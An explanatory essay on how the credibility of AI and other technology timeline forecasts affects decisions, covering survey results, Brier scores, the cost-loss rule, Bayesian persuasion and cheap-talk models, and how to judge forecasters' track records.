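# How the Credibility of Technology Timelines Affects Decisions About Imminent Capabilities

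## What a technology timeline says, and how credibility differs from accuracy

A technology timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will exist. Governments have relied on such forecasts for other countries' nuclear weapons and missiles, industries have relied on them for rival computers, and security agencies now plan around estimates of when a quantum computer will break today's encryption. In recent years much of the argument has been about artificial intelligence (AI), where "timelines" usually means the time left until AI systems can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Ministers, chief executives and investors have to decide whether to act on a forecast before anyone can know whether it was right. Their decisions therefore depend on how credible they find it, and they can believe an inaccurate forecast or doubt an accurate one.

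### What a complete forecast contains

A complete timeline has a named capability, a test for its arrival, and probabilities over dates. All three appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). The capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The test is whether more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

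The survey's probabilities apply only "supposing that it happens". Multiplying them by the 80% chance that it happens gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. The panel's overall probability therefore reaches 50% some years after 2050, the date in the survey's headline finding.

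Tests vary a good deal in quality. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an August forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), defines an "Automated Coder" as AI good enough that the leading developer, if forced to give up either its human programmers or its AI coding tools, would give up the programmers. This definition is precise about the level of ability, but no company is likely to make that choice in practice, so an outsider would have to infer the answer. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, gives no test at all for its last prediction for the coming year, which reads only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that without a definition nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong. The omission is odd, because the report rates its own past predictions and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right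 and three as wrong.

### What a single date hides

Most forecasts reach the public as a single year, which leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with Daniel Kokotajlo's published estimates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, is known for short timelines. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Both "2028" and "probably not by 2028" would be honest reports of this distribution. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Ord's own distribution, for AI that could take over the world if its goals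 were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

The date depends at least as much on which capability is being forecast. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asked them about two capabilities in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results from 1,580 respondents. The even-odds year was 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The gap was even wider in the previous round, when the years were 2047 and 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, say the occupation date is later because it requires economic deployment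 as well as capability, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey say the reason for so large a gap is unclear. Wording alone may explain some of it, since Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the date by ten to fifteen years even within one definition. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the task figure has had far wider coverage than the occupation figure, so readers mostly see the earlier date.

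Economic impact is a further step away, and here too one population can appear to hold both short and long timelines. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

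One person's forecasts can show a similar gap between when a capability arrives and when the most important decisions are made. The newsletter Multiplier uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But Greenblatt also estimated when the decisions that matter most for the outcome will occur, and he placed only about 40% of their importance before 2033 and another 40% after 2036. A student choosing a degree or a ministry planning a new agency might reasonably care more about the second set of dates.

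### The spread of AI forecasts in late 2026

Published AI forecasts now run from 2027 to the end of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the automated researcher a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe much faster capability gains as likely within a year or two. In an October survey of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra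 celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The AI Impacts survey gives much later dates, 2042 and 2098, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose conditional medians are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AI Impacts' researchers answered in December 2024 and the institute's panel in April and May 2026, so neither group had seen the evidence that moved the near-term forecasters this autumn. The age of the forecasts does not explain all of the disagreement, however. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, wrote in November that usage data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter research tasks than the influential forecasts predicted, and Sarma and colleagues found that people with the same training, employer and data still reach very different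 conclusions.

### Accuracy, calibration and missed dates

Accuracy is how well forecasts match what happens. A common measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

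A single score of 0.64, though poor, cannot show whether 20% was the right number. That takes many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If one of five such events occurs, a forecaster who said 20% each time averages (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16. A confident sceptic who said 0% each time was right four times out of five but does worse, averaging 0.20. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, though. Someone who had given 90% to the event that occurred and 5% to each of the others would have averaged 0.004.

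For the same reason, one missed date does not refute a probability. Kokotajlo's 27% for arrival by 2028 left a 73% chance of no arrival by then. A sceptic might give 5%, which leaves 95%. If 2028 ends without the event, that is weak evidence against Kokotajlo, and an observer who was undecided between the two should lower their confidence in him from 50% to about 43%. If the event occurs by then, that confidence should rise to about 84%.

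By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution put a 28% probability on the event within the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% within the next. If the current term ends without the event, half of the remaining probability falls before about January 2033, so his median moves from 2030 to roughly the start of 2033. To a critic, he would seem to be moving the date to avoid being wrong, but the later median follows from his original forecast.

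A missed date counts more against a forecaster who was more confident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, he gave a 5% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2030. Its absence then would favour a forecaster who had said 50%, because that forecaster gave the outcome ten times the probability.

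Forecasts of AGI itself have no such record yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. For now, forecasters can score only nearer and narrower questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that on those questions most groups expected slower progress over the past eighteen months than occurred. That record helps less in judging AGI timelines than one might hope. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and still hold very different AGI dates, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

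### Credibility and imminence

A forecast's credibility is how much it changes a decision-maker's beliefs. If an official thinks a capability is 5% likely within three years, then raises that estimate to 15% after reading a forecast, the forecast has some credibility with that official, though it may have none with a colleague. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the claim and what happens, credibility also depends on the source and the audience.

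The credibility of a claim can change with its audience, its source or its form, even when the other two stay fixed. On the Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 91% of Anthropic's staff share the view held by 39% of US adults in the survey by Sacher and colleagues. The staff see more of the technology but also have a stake in its success, so the difference alone does not show an outsider which group to believe. The title under which Christiano and Wiblin published their lectures relies on the speaker's reputation for care before the reader has seen any evidence. This is not unreasonable, since most readers cannot check the evidence, but it is an appeal to the person. On the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors chose a story partly because people find a scenario more pressing and real than an abstract argument. Yet every added detail makes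 a story less likely to come true exactly as told, so the details that make a scenario vivid can raise its credibility while lowering its probability.

People also disagree about which source should have persuaded them. A November report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, was the biggest reason Lifland moved his median estimate for when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive from about 2030 to 2027. Thezvi replied that the AI companies' own statements should have moved him much of the way months earlier.

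A capability is *imminent* if it may arrive before a response to it could take full effect. Imminence therefore also depends on the response's lead time, which runs from the decision to its full effect. A flaw that attackers will be able to exploit in six months is not imminent for a firm that can repair its software in a week, but it is for a government that needs two years to pass a law. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from plan to influence, and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. The book therefore has about a 20% chance of coming too late, even though the median date for the technology is 2038. On Kokotajlo's older distribution, a programme that would finish in January 2029 had a 28% chance of being too late, and one that would finish in January 2033 had a 63% chance.

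For a plain warning that a capability will arrive by a certain date, belief and accuracy combine as follows.

| | The capability arrives by the date | The capability does not arrive by the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-makers believe the warning** | They can prepare, if the lead time allows | False alarm: they pay for a response that they did not yet need |
| **Decision-makers do not believe it** | They face the capability unprepared, although someone warned them | They save the cost of a response |

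The table is a simplification, since one event does not make a 20% forecast accurate or inaccurate. It also leaves out the missed warning, an event that no warning preceded. But it shows why the decision is difficult, since people can choose only the row when they decide and learn the column afterwards. The level of belief that is enough to justify acting is called an action threshold, and it may be well below 50%. How governments, companies and investors actually respond when a source they trust tells them a capability is close is a separate question. Both the threshold and the wisdom of those responses depend on how the harm from acting too late compares with the harm from acting too soon.

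## How much belief is enough to act on

Meteorologists worked out how high a probability must be to justify action long before anyone applied the idea to technology. A typical user of their forecasts is a fruit grower who hears in the evening that there is a 30% chance of frost. The grower can either pay to heat the orchard overnight or leave it unheated, and so needs a threshold probability for deciding when to heat. That threshold depends on the grower's own costs.

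### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of protection and L the loss that it would prevent. The grower who protects pays C whether or not frost comes. The grower who does not protect loses L if frost comes and nothing otherwise, which averages *p*L when frost has probability *p*. Protection is cheaper on average when C is less than *p*L, or in other words when

*p* > C/L.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits this rule to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The central idea, the ratio of cost to loss, is older. In *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, Liljas and Murphy (1994) trace it to papers Ångström published in 1919 and 1922.

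If protection takes 2 units of resources (C) and an unprotected event loses 40 (L), the threshold for acting is C/L = 2/40, or 5%. Across 100 occasions with a 5% chance of the event, always protecting takes 200 units, and never protecting loses the same amount on average, from five losses of 40. Above 5%, protecting is the better policy, even when the event is unlikely.

Few responses prevent the whole loss. If protection averts only a fraction *e* of it, the grower who protects still expects to lose (1 − *e*)*p*L on top of C, and the rule becomes *p* > C/(*e*L). With *e* = 0.5, the threshold doubles to 10%. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) gets the same rule by dividing C by the "protectable" part of the loss. That part can be much smaller than the total. Thompson (1972) surveyed American farms and businesses for *The Potential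 Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* and estimated that adequate warning could have averted $5.3 billion of $12.7 billion in annual weather losses, or about 42%.

For a technology, *e* depends heavily on lead time. A law that takes effect two years after a capability arrives cannot prevent the harm done in those two years. News that a capability is closer than expected may therefore raise *p* and lower *e* together. Suppose the news raises the probability of arrival within the planning period from 8% to 12%, but cuts the share of the loss that a slow programme could avert from 100% to 40%. The threshold for starting that programme rises from 5% to 12.5%, so a programme that was worth starting before the news no longer is. The news is then a reason to take a quicker measure instead.

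Thresholds in real use are mostly low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of C/L from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In each of these trades, a sensible operator regularly pays to guard against something that probably won't happen. "It probably won't happen" is therefore a poor reason for inaction unless the speaker knows that the threshold is above 50%.

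### What a warning does to belief

The rule assumes *p* is known, but an official usually has to estimate it from a prior belief and a warning of uncertain quality. Suppose the official thinks a dangerous capability has a 2% chance of arriving within the relevant period, and a source then warns that it will. The official expects from experience that this source will warn in 80% of cases where the capability arrives and 10% of cases where it does not.

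Out of 1,000 such cases, the capability arrives in 20, and the source warns in 16 of them. It does not arrive in the other 980, and the source warns in 98 of those. The official therefore hears 114 warnings, of which 16 are true, so belief after a warning should be 16/114, or about 14%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form gives

P(event, given a warning) = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)],

where *h* is the share of true cases that bring a warning (the hit rate) and *f* is the share of false cases that do (the false-alarm rate).

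At a threshold of 5%, the official should act on every warning, although about 86% of them will prove false. Over the 1,000 cases, protection costs 114 × 2 = 228 and averts 16 losses of 40, or 640. The 98 responses to false warnings do not by themselves show that the source was bad or the official gullible.

A warning multiplies the prior odds by the ratio *h*/*f*, here 8. Raising a 2% belief to 5% takes a ratio of about 2.6. A source that always warns has a ratio of 1, so its warning should leave the official's belief at 2%, even though the source can truthfully claim to have predicted every event that occurred. A source that warns in 90% of true cases and 80% of false ones can claim nearly as much, but its warning raises belief only to 2.2%.

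Whether a warning changes a listener's decision can depend on what the listener believed beforehand. An official whose belief starts at 0.5% reaches only 3.9% after the warning and should still do nothing. One who starts at 10% should already be acting, so the warning changes no decision even though it raises belief to 47%. The source is still useful to this second official because, if it does not warn, belief falls to 2.4% and the official can stop paying for protection.

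### Accurate, or only credible enough?

In a single decision, all that matters is whether the official's belief is above or below the 5% threshold. An official at 14% and an official at 60% take the same action, so a source that wants action only has to raise the official's belief above 5%. The source's accuracy affects the average loss from listening to it over many decisions. The averages below assume C = 2, L = 40, *e* = 1 and a 2% prior.

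| What the official relies on | Calculation | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings, so no protection | 2% × 40 | 0.80 |
| The source above, but the official ignores it | 2% × 40 | 0.80 |
| The source above, and the official believes it | 11.4% × 2 + 0.4% × 40 | 0.39 |
| A similar source with half the false-alarm rate | 6.5% × 2 + 0.4% × 40 | 0.29 |
| A source that warns at random, which the official mistakes for the one above | 11.4% × 2 + 1.77% × 40 | 0.94 |
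| A perfect source | 2% × 2 | 0.04 |

This official gains nothing from an accurate source they don't believe, and believing an inaccurate one does harm, since they pay for protection at random and still suffer most of the losses. Credibility is therefore enough to make the official act, but acting is worthwhile only if the source is also accurate. Even a source that is far from perfect can cut costs by half. Halving its false-alarm rate saves a further quarter of the cost, although the official responds to each warning in the same way.

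Meteorologists distinguish a forecast's quality from its value. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) defines quality as accuracy and value as what users gain by acting on the forecasts. Murphy also includes consistency, which means the forecast matches what the forecaster really thinks.

Forecasts can become more valuable without becoming more accurate. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, concluded that weather forecasters could make their forecasts worth more by communicating them in a better form. Thompson later estimated that telling users in the United States how uncertain each forecast was, so that they could apply their own thresholds, would save $322 million a year. He estimated that scientific progress that allowed error-free decisions would save another $417 million. These are rough figures from a survey, but they suggest that a large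 part of the benefit was available with existing science.

An overall accuracy score can also understate a forecast's value to people with much to lose. The Brier skill score measures how much a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of someone who always quotes the long-run average. Richardson explains that it equals the forecasts' average value to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The European weather centre's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, had a skill score of only 0.06. Yet the users they suited best, whose thresholds were very low, got about 60% of the benefit they would have got from a perfect forecast. AI forecasters who score poorly overall might likewise be useful to someone with a 5% threshold, although this would have to be shown from their record at low probabilities.

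A biased source can also be good enough to act on if its bias can be measured and corrected. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, when half of a weather centre's simulations predict an event, it happens only 40% of the time. The centre can check past cases and report 40% instead of 50%. The same correction would work for a technology forecaster who always exaggerated by the same amount, but it requires a long record of settled forecasts, which nobody yet has for AGI.

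### Sources with something to gain

The analysis so far assumes that the source has no stake in what the official does. Many sources of timelines do have a stake, because they sell the technology, regulate it, compete with its makers or fear it. Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from such a source, and the answer depends on what the source can commit to.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists call cheap talk. A sender who knows the truth gives a receiver a message that the receiver cannot verify before acting, and sending it does not itself affect the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel found that a sender whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the original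 proof, so the theorem still holds.

A company cannot credibly give a ministry an exact date for a capability if it wants the ministry to prepare earlier than the ministry would choose to. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and the company knows the date. The ministry wants its preparations to finish exactly on that date, while the company wants them to finish a year earlier. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual finish and the one it prefers. If the ministry took exact dates at face value, the company would always name a date one year too early. The ministry would learn to add a year, the company would then subtract two, and so on.

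A coarse statement can be credible. Suppose the company wants the ministry to prepare a year early and can say either "within seven years" or "later than that". The ministry, taking the middle of each range, will aim for 3.5 or 8.5 years. If the company knows the date is seven years away, it wants the ministry to aim for six, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the statements. If the date is earlier it prefers the first statement, and if later the second, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted preparations only three months early, it could credibly distinguish four ranges. If it wanted them two and a half years early, the ministry would learn nothing. Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extremes, in which a sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything and one with directly opposed interests can credibly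 reveal nothing.

Sources usually face some penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to communication in which senders can withhold facts but cannot lie. The larger the penalty a source would face for a false statement, the more decision-makers can trust its claims without supporting evidence.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender who cannot lie can still do a lot to influence a decision. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that belief reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the result honestly.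 If there is no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of the time.

The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so it points to guilt for those 30 and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge, who knows exactly how the investigation works, correctly concludes that each of these 60 defendants has a 50% chance of being guilty. That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60, although everyone knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

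The same design works on the official with a 2% prior and a 5% threshold. A source that wants the official to act would warn in every true case and in about 39% of false ones, or 40% of the time overall. The official's belief after each warning would be exactly 5%, just enough to act on. The warnings would be honest and calibrated, because 5% of them would come true. The official would act in 40% of cases at an average cost of 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, the same as with no source. The official would therefore gain nothing from having correct beliefs, and the source would get the whole benefit.

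Persuasion works just as well to prevent action. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, above its 5% threshold, and would restrict it by default. A developer that wants to avoid restriction can design a safety test that passes every safe system and also 47% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the regulator's belief falls to 5%, low enough to leave the system alone, and about 95% of systems pass. The regulator's average loss stays at 2, the same as if it restricted every system.

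The source can obtain action in at most *p*/*t* of cases, where *p* is the prior and *t* the threshold. This is a drawback of the cost-loss rule, which recommends low thresholds when the stakes are high, because the source can reach a low threshold easily. An official who could commit in advance to acting only when belief reaches 10% would force the source to design a more informative test. The source would then warn 20% of the time, and the official's average cost would fall to 0.40. Robertson extends the prosecutor example to a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than a wrongful acquittal. If the judge loses twice as much from a wrongful conviction as they gain from a right verdict, the threshold is 75%. The prosecutor can then secure convictions in only 40% of cases, and the share of right verdicts rises from 70% to 90%.

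A stricter standard helps only if the source can improve its evidence enough to meet it. The warnings from the ordinary source in the table justify a belief of 14%. If the source is already providing the best evidence it can, an official who insists on 20% will ignore warnings that deserve action and incur a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.39.

The prosecutor's power also depends on strong assumptions. The source must commit to a method and report whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers register a trial before starting it, and that elsewhere their result is an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve. The source must also know what its audience already believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know the judge's prior. Such a prosecutor has reason to aim past the threshold for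 action, because the design above would raise an official's belief from 1% to only 2.5%, which is too low to prompt action.

Suspicion does harm even when it is mistaken. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models credibility as the chance that an official report escaped interference, when the reader cannot tell whether it did. For the source with the 80% hit rate, if the official thinks there is more than about a one in four chance that someone would have ordered a warning regardless of the evidence, belief after a warning stays below 5%, and the official ignores the source completely, even if nobody has ever interfered with it.

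Sincere disagreement can look much like manipulation. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara consider senders and receivers who start from different beliefs. A researcher who gives a capability a 20% chance expects the ordinary test to produce a warning 24% of the time, while the official, who gives it a 2% chance, expects a warning 11% of the time. The researcher will therefore press for the test more eagerly than the official thinks reasonable, even though the researcher doesn't want to mislead anyone.

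### Where the rule runs into difficulty

The rule needs a figure for L, which nobody has for a new technology. Zhu and colleagues admit that some losses, such as deaths, do not translate into money, and that even in weather forecasting little is known about most users' ratios. An official can often avoid the problem by calculating how large a loss protection would have to prevent to be worthwhile. At a belief of 14% and a cost of 2, that threshold is about 14. The official then has to judge only whether the loss would exceed it, which is much easier than estimating the loss itself.

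When the size of the loss is uncertain, the decision should be based on the average loss rather than the most likely one. Suppose the capability has a 90% chance of doing damage of 10 and a 10% chance of doing damage of 310. The average loss is 40, which puts the threshold for acting at 5%. An official who planned for the most likely loss of 10 would set the threshold at 20% and wrongly ignore a warning that put the chance of the capability arriving at 14%.

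The averaging becomes harder to accept as the stakes grow. If L is two million and C is still 2, the threshold is one in a million, and almost any story about disaster will pass it. One objection is that nobody can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million. Weather forecasting has a milder version of this problem. Zhu and colleagues tested a system that ran 14 simulations, so the smallest signal of danger it could give was one simulation predicting the event. Users with very low thresholds got worse results from it than they would have from the long-run average. A second objection is that an extreme measure may have its own tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, and an official may not know which chance is larger. A third is that there are countless threats of this kind, and money spent on one is not available for the others. These are not reasons to avoid acting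 on a 5% or 14% belief, where forecasters can build up a record.

Course notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* point out that a small chance of catastrophe may fall below C/L and still ruin the user if it happens. Minimising average cost suits someone who will face the same choice many times, but a firm that a single loss would bankrupt cannot rely on later choices to even out the result. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the user. A risk-averse user gives extra weight to the large loss, which lowers the threshold for acting. The rule also assumes a choice between acting now and never acting, so it does not cover an official who can wait for better evidence.

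Forecasts usually have several audiences, and one plain warning cannot suit them all. If the probability is 14%, a hospital with a threshold of 5% should act, but a ministry with a threshold of 20% should not. If the source says only "it is coming", either the ministry acts when it should not or the hospital fails to act when it should. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) measures the difference for forecasts of unusually warm temperatures. One day ahead, a single forecast was useful only to people with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting points or models, were useful from 0.01 to 0.71. A bare yes or no loses most in long-range forecasts. By ten days ahead, the single forecast gave even the users it suited best no more than 5% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, compared with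 26% or more for the ensemble.

A full distribution over dates lets each reader apply their own threshold for acting. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% should look at the forecast's 90th percentile for rainfall and act if it is above zero. Similarly, a planner using a technology timeline should look for the date by which the cumulative probability reaches their threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's overall figure for AGI is roughly 20% by 2039, so a planner with a 20% threshold should aim to be ready by that year. The panel's median date has no special importance for that decision. A source that publishes only one date chooses a threshold for all its readers. Sources that exaggerate to reach cautious readers also push less cautious ones into needless responses, and people who have responded to enough false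 alarms may stop listening.

Supporters of robust decision methods, which look for choices that hold up under many assumptions, would reply that an official should not pretend to have a single value of *p*. Their simplest rule, minimax, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the cost-loss problem, that means always protecting, since C is less than L. Because the rule ignores probability, an official who followed it would respond to every threat anyone could imagine.

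More useful versions of the analysis keep a range of probabilities. Suppose the official is sure of the source's 80% hit rate but knows only that its false-alarm rate is between 10% and 40%. Belief after a warning is then between 3.9% and 14%, a range that includes the 5% threshold for acting. If protection averts the whole loss, acting costs 2, while not acting could cost as much as 5.6 on average. Acting could cost at most 0.43 more on average than not acting, while not acting could cost up to 3.6 more than acting. Acting therefore has both the lower worst-case expected cost and the lower maximum regret, so the official can decide by either measure without knowing the exact false-alarm rate.

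If protection averts only half the loss, the two tests give different answers. The worst average cost is 4.8 with action and 5.6 without, which favours acting. The largest regret is 1.2 with action and 0.8 without, which favours holding back. Robust methods can show when uncertainty about a source does not affect the decision. When it does, the official still has to choose between rules by judging which kind of mistake is worse.

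Forecasters have measured how much this sort of caution costs. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) compared several rules on forecasts of cloud height at Seattle made five hours ahead, using a table of costs for landing and taking off. Minimising average cost led to expenses equal to 10.3% of protectable losses. A rule that put a margin of error around each probability and guarded against the worse end raised expenses to 11.2% of protectable losses, an increase of about 9%. Simply preparing for weather one category worse than the forecast raised them to 13.2%, an increase of 28% over the first rule.

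## What makes a claim of imminent capability believable

The official in the earlier examples knew from experience how often a source warned correctly and how often it raised a false alarm. Nobody knows these rates for people who forecast AGI, so listeners rely on indirect signs. They look at a forecaster's past record and reasoning, whether independent methods agree, and what the forecaster gives up by making the claim. They may also ask for a demonstration or an inspection by outsiders. All six can make a claim more believable, but some are much better indicators of accuracy than others.

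### Past record

Some of the forecasts people made in 2025 can now be checked. In October 2026, Todd, who publishes a newsletter about AGI, scored his own and other people's, including forecasts from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
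| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time on METR's tests | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
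| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Every forecast in the table was too low. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months. Mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although full validation could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

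Some of the people who assess these forecasts have a stake in the results. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow helps his case, though he also reports that two of his own five formal forecasts were badly wrong. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, concluded that events had moved 70–90% as fast as its scenario. At that pace, the 16 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to August 2026 covered roughly 11 to 14 months of its timeline. That is a good result for such a detailed scenario, but it comes from the group's assessment of its own work.

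Six misses in the same direction are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Todd traces much of his error to one open question in early 2025, whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue. Anyone who guessed wrong about that would be too low on almost everything. If the errors on *n* questions have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, they provide as much information about a forecaster's average bias as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions would. Six questions with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 6/4, or 1.5, independent questions.

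The direction of the error can also change quickly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described seemingly good arguments for very fast progress that year, but the progress had not happened by August. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that Kokotajlo's team had pushed its forecast for fully autonomous coding back to the early 2030s. A forecaster who always expected faster progress would have looked wrong at the end of 2025 and right by the following autumn. Eighteen months of results may therefore reflect the period more than the forecaster's skill.

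Forecasters who check their own predictions early make themselves easier to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast that the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, up from about five for the previous one, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. Her forecast had not failed, since METR's estimate was still below her median and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But readers now know which way she thinks she tends to err and can allow for it.

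### Stated reasoning

A listener who cannot check a forecaster's track record can still examine the argument. The most serious objection to taking such arguments at face value concerns estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Critics say these estimates are too unreliable to inform policy, and that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept one.

One way to estimate a probability is induction from similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by a fifth. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from these whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or lose control of one. The second way is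 deduction from a theory. This works for asteroid impacts because they are purely physical events, but nobody has a theory of that kind for AI, which leaves only personal judgement. Critics complain that stating such a judgement as "10%" makes it seem as reliable as the many published probabilities that do come from a tested method.

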